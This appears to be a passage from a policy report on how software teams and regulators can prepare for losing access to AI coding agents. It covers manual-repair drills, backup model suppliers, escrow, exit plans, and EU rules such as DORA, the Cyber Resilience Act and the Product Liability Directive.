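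A team can find out most directly whether it could cope without its agent by switching off its AI tools for a day. Someone plants a fault in a copy of the system, and the others try to find and repair it. With five engineers at $120 an hour, this costs $4,800. Four such days a year cost $19,200 and take 1.6% of the team's working time.

The best evidence for such practice comes from other fields. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed experiments on skill loss and found that people lose a lot of skill after a year without practice, more on mental tasks than physical ones. Aviation authorities encourage pilots to fly manually for a similar reason. Nobody has shown how often programmers would need to practise.

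Most of the sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed are based on experience and opinion, and the researchers say that these practices still need testing. A company could test a practice by asking a randomly chosen half of its teams to adopt it, then timing how long every team takes to repair comparable faults without AI a year later. It should publish results only by team. One reviewed source warns against tracking individual scores, and people who expect to be graded may hide what they don't understand.

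### Second suppliers, escrow and exit plans

A second model supplier protects a customer when the first one raises its prices, bans the customer or has an outage. The backup is most dependable if the team uses it regularly. In the earlier example, a change costs $102.50 with the weaker open-weight model and $90 with the leading one, so sending every tenth change to the weaker model adds only $1.25 to the average cost of a change. The team also has to keep its instructions and tests working with both models. For customers outside the United States, the backup should be an open-weight model, since an order like the one in June 2026 could cover several American suppliers at once.

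Software escrow helps when the company that made a program closes or stops supporting it. The company deposits the source code with a third party, which releases it to customers after an event named in the contract, such as bankruptcy. Escrow often costs a few thousand dollars a year, and more if the third party also checks that it can build a working program from the deposit. The check is worth paying for because without it, customers discover missing files only when it is too late to ask for them.

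Even a complete deposit gives the customer a program that is dead in Naur's sense, because the people who understood it are gone. A coding agent can help revive it, especially if the deposit includes the tests and the recorded reasons for the design.

Escrow for the AI models themselves would be much harder. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise customers a copy. Anyone else who stored those weights would be a target for theft, and a government could forbid releasing them.

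An exit plan covers what will replace a supplier, who will make the switch and how long it will take. To test a plan for a coding agent, a team could work for a week with only the reserve model. If the team makes 100 changes a week, the test costs an extra $1,250 at the prices above. The most useful result is a list of the changes that the reserve model couldn't make, because the team still needs engineers for those.

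### Whether Europe's finance rules cover coding agents

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to make such plans since January 2025. There is good reason to require them, since outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to the first annual DORA report, cited in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

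Under DORA, a bank must list the processes that depend on outside technology suppliers and test its continuity plans at least once a year. Before it signs a contract for an important service, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It also needs a documented and tested exit plan for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it in-house, but it doesn't have to have a second supplier.

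DORA covers ongoing "digital and data services" from suppliers, which almost certainly include a subscription to a coding agent. But it requires an exit plan only for services that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would seriously harm a bank's finances, services or legal compliance.

Payments are a critical function, but they continue when the agent is down. A bank could therefore classify its agent as an office tool and make no exit plan for it. That is reasonable if the bank's engineers can repair the payment system themselves. If they can't, a fault during an agent outage could stop payments for days, and the bank should treat the agent as supporting a critical function. DORA's definitions don't mention this case, so it would help if supervisors clarified it in guidance.

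European supervisors can also oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials said on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future, but gave no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Britain has a similar scheme and had named nine suppliers by mid-November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

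For now, DORA affects AI developers mainly through their customers' contracts. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) lists the terms that banks have to demand, including rights to audit the supplier, end the contract and get their data back. The European Supervisory Authorities' statement of 31 July, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), adds no legal duties for AI suppliers. It deals almost entirely with attackers who use AI, with little on what happens when a bank loses access to its own AI tools.

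Direct oversight would give supervisors limited power over suppliers. They can fine a critical supplier up to 1% of its average daily turnover per day, for up to six months, if it withholds information or resists an inspection, but not if it rejects their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service, which would cause the loss of access that an exit plan is meant to cover.

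DORA also requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves away. This helps in a commercial dispute or a planned closure, but it would not have helped in June 2026, because a contract can't oblige a company to break an export ban. An exit plan that the bank has tested is therefore more useful than the contract's promises.

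### Who must maintain software, and who pays for harm

DORA covers only finance. Two other European laws apply to software more widely.

| Law | When it applies | Who has the duty | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Software made for in-house use, most purely online services |
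| Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 8 December 2026 | Manufacturers, and in some cases importers and others | Businesses' own losses, free non-commercial software |

The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers deal with security flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Security updates must normally be free. Manufacturers also have to list the main components in their software, which helps them check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

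Manufacturers must already report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a full notification, and 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that people find, so reporting is only a small part of handling them. Once the rest of the Act applies, manufacturers will have to deal with the other flaws too.

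Suppose a small company builds an app with an agent in one weekend and sells it in Europe in 2028. It then has to keep the app secure for five years. If the app needs 20 security fixes a year, all 100 fixes would cost $9,000 with the agent, at $90 each, or $48,000 by hand. The agent makes the duty affordable, but the company still has to fix the app if the agent's price rises or it loses access to the agent. The Act doesn't require the company to be able to make repairs without its AI supplier.

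If the company closes, the Act requires it to warn the authorities and its users, but nobody else has to take over the repairs. So customers who depend on the app still have a reason to ask for escrow.

Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. Foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to open-source software for commercial use count as "stewards". They need a security policy and will have some reporting duties, but face no fines. A manufacturer that includes an open-source component is responsible for the security of the whole product. If it finds a flaw in the component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. These duties move some of the work from volunteers to the companies that profit from their software.

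Many companies may not be ready for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A survey by two open-source organisations, cited in Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), found that 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it. Greenbone sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in making companies worry.

The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It expressly covers software and AI. If an update to a medical app causes a patient to take the wrong dose, the app's manufacturer is liable whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needs to be safe.

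The directive gives manufacturers a reason to understand their own code, because a company that can't explain how its program works will find it hard to defend that program in court. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A shop whose booking program fails has to rely on its contract. Manufacturers will often have to rely on their contracts too to recover money from an AI supplier, and suppliers' standard terms usually limit how much the supplier pays.

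Countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but in June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person normally can't use the directive to sue a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a late correction settled the starting date, so products already on sale by 8 December remain under the old rules.

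### What public money could provide

Laws can make companies maintain their products, but they don't provide spare computers or train new experts. The European Union has chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", public computing centres that start-ups and small firms can use, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for a few much larger centres. The United States began piloting a national AI research resource in 2024. A federal task force had earlier estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

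These programmes mainly support research and new AI products. A hospital that loses its agent would need computers within hours. Running 100 servers like the one in the earlier example all year would cost about $21 million. A government could pay much less for the right to take over existing servers in an emergency, but it would need to test beforehand that hospitals could use them.

Those servers would need an open-weight model. Swiss public institutions released one called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised $152 million over five years for open models from Ai2, a non-profit institute. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every three days in the first half of 2026, so public projects on this scale won't match the leading models. Governments could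 get more for their money by checking, adapting and hosting the best existing open-weight models.

Paying open-source maintainers is probably the best value of these measures, because thousands of systems may depend on one small library. The attack on XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, shows the danger of leaving a library to one tired volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, took over much of the work and hid a backdoor in the code. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why logins had become half a second slower.

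Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for this kind of upkeep and had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects by the end of 2024. By comparison, assessing and fixing the 4,866 flaws still open in Anthropic's ledger would cost about $6.4 million, assuming each takes an hour to assess and ten hours to fix at $120 an hour. Anthropic earns that much in less than an hour. Finding people who know each library well enough is harder than paying them, so it makes sense to fund maintainers for years at a time, not only in emergencies.

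Subsidised training posts would cost much more. In the earlier example, the agent raised the cost of training a junior from $10,000 a year to $100,000. Covering the difference for eight years would cost $720,000 per expert, though real trainees would need less subsidy as they became more useful. In the model where the industry halved its intake, 160 trainees are missing, and replacing them would cost $14.4 million a year. A government can't easily tell which posts firms would have paid for anyway, and subsidising all 320 would double the cost.

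Governments already pay on this scale to train doctors. American public programmes spent more than $16 billion on hospital training posts in 2015. England's apprenticeship scheme covers at least 95% of training fees at small firms, but the firms pay the wages. In the example, the junior's pay and the seniors' time are the whole cost, so a subsidy for fees alone would help little. Governments could start more cheaply by paying for junior posts at open-source projects and public bodies, where the results benefit many others.

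### Whether these duties slow useful work and favour large firms

A fixed cost burdens small firms most. A law that costs every company $50,000 a year takes 5% of revenue from a company that earns $1 million and 0.005% from one that earns $1 billion.

Evidence from the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, suggests that the effect can be large. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related worry, that regulators come to depend on large companies' expertise and infrastructure to apply the rules.

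The newer laws make some allowances for small firms. DORA's duties depend on a firm's size and risk, and the smallest firms are exempt from several of them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Product Liability Directive lets a larger manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software maker.

Exit plans may even help small AI suppliers, because a bank that needs a tested alternative has a reason to buy from them. But the five-year support duty doesn't help a two-person company in this way, and it will probably keep some useful apps off the market. That loss is justified for a door lock or baby monitor that connects to the internet, but not for a program that could do little harm if it failed.

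Within a team, the slowdown is partly intentional. A rule that halves the number of changes a reviewer can accept makes sense for a payment system but would needlessly slow a prototype.

### Which remedies suit which systems

A rough calculation can show whether a remedy is worth its cost. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a team has to repair a serious fault without its agent, and that the four practice days, which cost $19,200 a year, shorten the repair by two days. They pay for themselves if each day of downtime costs more than

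$$\frac{\$19{,}200}{0.05 \times 2} = \$192{,}000$$

A large bank would lose more than that if payments stopped, but a small online shop would not. The calculation should also include harm to other people. If a state's benefits system fails, the state may lose little money while thousands of families can't pay their rent. Legal duties are most justified for this kind of harm because owners tend to leave it out.

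Each kind of system in the table also needs the remedies in the rows above it. Nobody has compared the remedies directly, so the order is a judgement based on their cost and the consequences of a failure.

| System | First priority | Next |
|---|---|---|
| A family's trip planner | None | None |
| An online shop | Recorded reasons for the design | Small changes, a second model in regular use |
| A company's payroll or a clinic's bookings | One person who understands each change | A yearly exit test, escrow for bought programs |
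| Bank payments, state benefits or a power grid | Regular practice at repair without AI | Two people who understand each part, an open-weight model on reserved servers, outside inspection |

For the shop, recording the reasons behind the code comes first because it is the cheapest remedy. For the most critical systems, practice at working without the AI comes first because it prepares the team for a loss of access from any cause. It also exposes gaps in the notes, the exit plan and the engineers' knowledge while there is still time to fix them. Funding for maintainers doesn't belong in any one row, since the shop and the power grid may both depend on the same volunteer's library.
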